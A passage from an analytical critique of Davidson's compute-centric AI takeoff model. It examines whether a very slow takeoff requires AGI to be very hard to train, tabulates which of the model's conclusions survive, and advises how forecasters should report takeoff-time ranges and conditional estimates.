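### Very slow takeoff

Davidson claims that a very slow takeoff requires AGI to be very hard to train. He thinks that if AI had enormous economic effects before AGI, those effects would attract investment and speed up research. Effective compute would then grow quickly and would probably reach the training requirement for AGI within about ten years, rather than decades, unless that requirement were extremely high.

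This argument does not depend on the values of r or σ. If the 20% mark is above 10^29 FLOP, a 20-year takeoff at the toy model's speeds implies a gap of 9 OOMs, which puts the requirement above 10^38 FLOP. At the recent growth rate, the requirement would be around 10^50 FLOP, far above even the evolution anchor.

But the claim depends on compute continuing to grow quickly and on more compute being able to overcome whatever obstacle remains. Suppose that AI automates the easy tasks, and the rest need data that nobody can easily collect. Investors might then lose interest. If effective compute grew by only 0.1 OOMs a year, a 20-year takeoff would cross just 2 OOMs, and AGI might need no more than about 10^31 FLOP. AGI would arguably still be hard to develop, but not because of its training requirement, so the claim would no longer hold as a statement about compute.

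### What survives

| Conclusion | Does it survive? | What it then rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff lasts about 3 years | No; the range is 7 weeks to 17 years | The gap and the growth of effective compute |
| Software progress accelerates by itself after AGI | Undecided | Measurements of r at AI companies |
| Software becomes several times more efficient within a year of AGI | Yes, if the first doubling takes about a month and r is at least 0.4 | The number of AGIs that developers can run and how well they work in parallel |
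| Automating 75% of tasks raises output at least fourfold | Yes | People moving to the remaining tasks |
| It could raise output 64-fold | No; the median upper bound is 16 | Evidence about σ when AI labour is abundant |
| Full automation raises economic growth about tenfold | Only with a high enough σ or better technology | Substitution between AI and physical capital |
| AI's help shortens takeoff | Yes, by anything from 5% to more than 90% | AI being able to do part of the research |
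| A wider gap brings AGI sooner | Only if the requirement and the other inputs stay fixed | AI at the 20% mark being useful in research |
| A very slow takeoff requires AGI to be very hard to train | Yes, while compute keeps growing quickly | Measured growth, and compute being the main obstacle |

A forecaster can report takeoff time as a range, provided that they also state the input limits and exclude impossible combinations of inputs. A range of "seven weeks to 17 years" means little unless readers know that it assumes a gap of 1 to 8 orders of magnitude.

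A conditional statement suits a result that depends mainly on one disputed input. For example, if the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, takeoff lasts about four years. Readers can substitute their own gap without accepting anyone's view of chimpanzees or IQ.

When the answer depends mainly on the choice of variable, it is better to give no number. Without data on r, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over 1/r gets a 17% chance of self-accelerating software progress, while one who spreads it evenly over r gets 83%. Averaging the two figures would only hide the effect of that choice.
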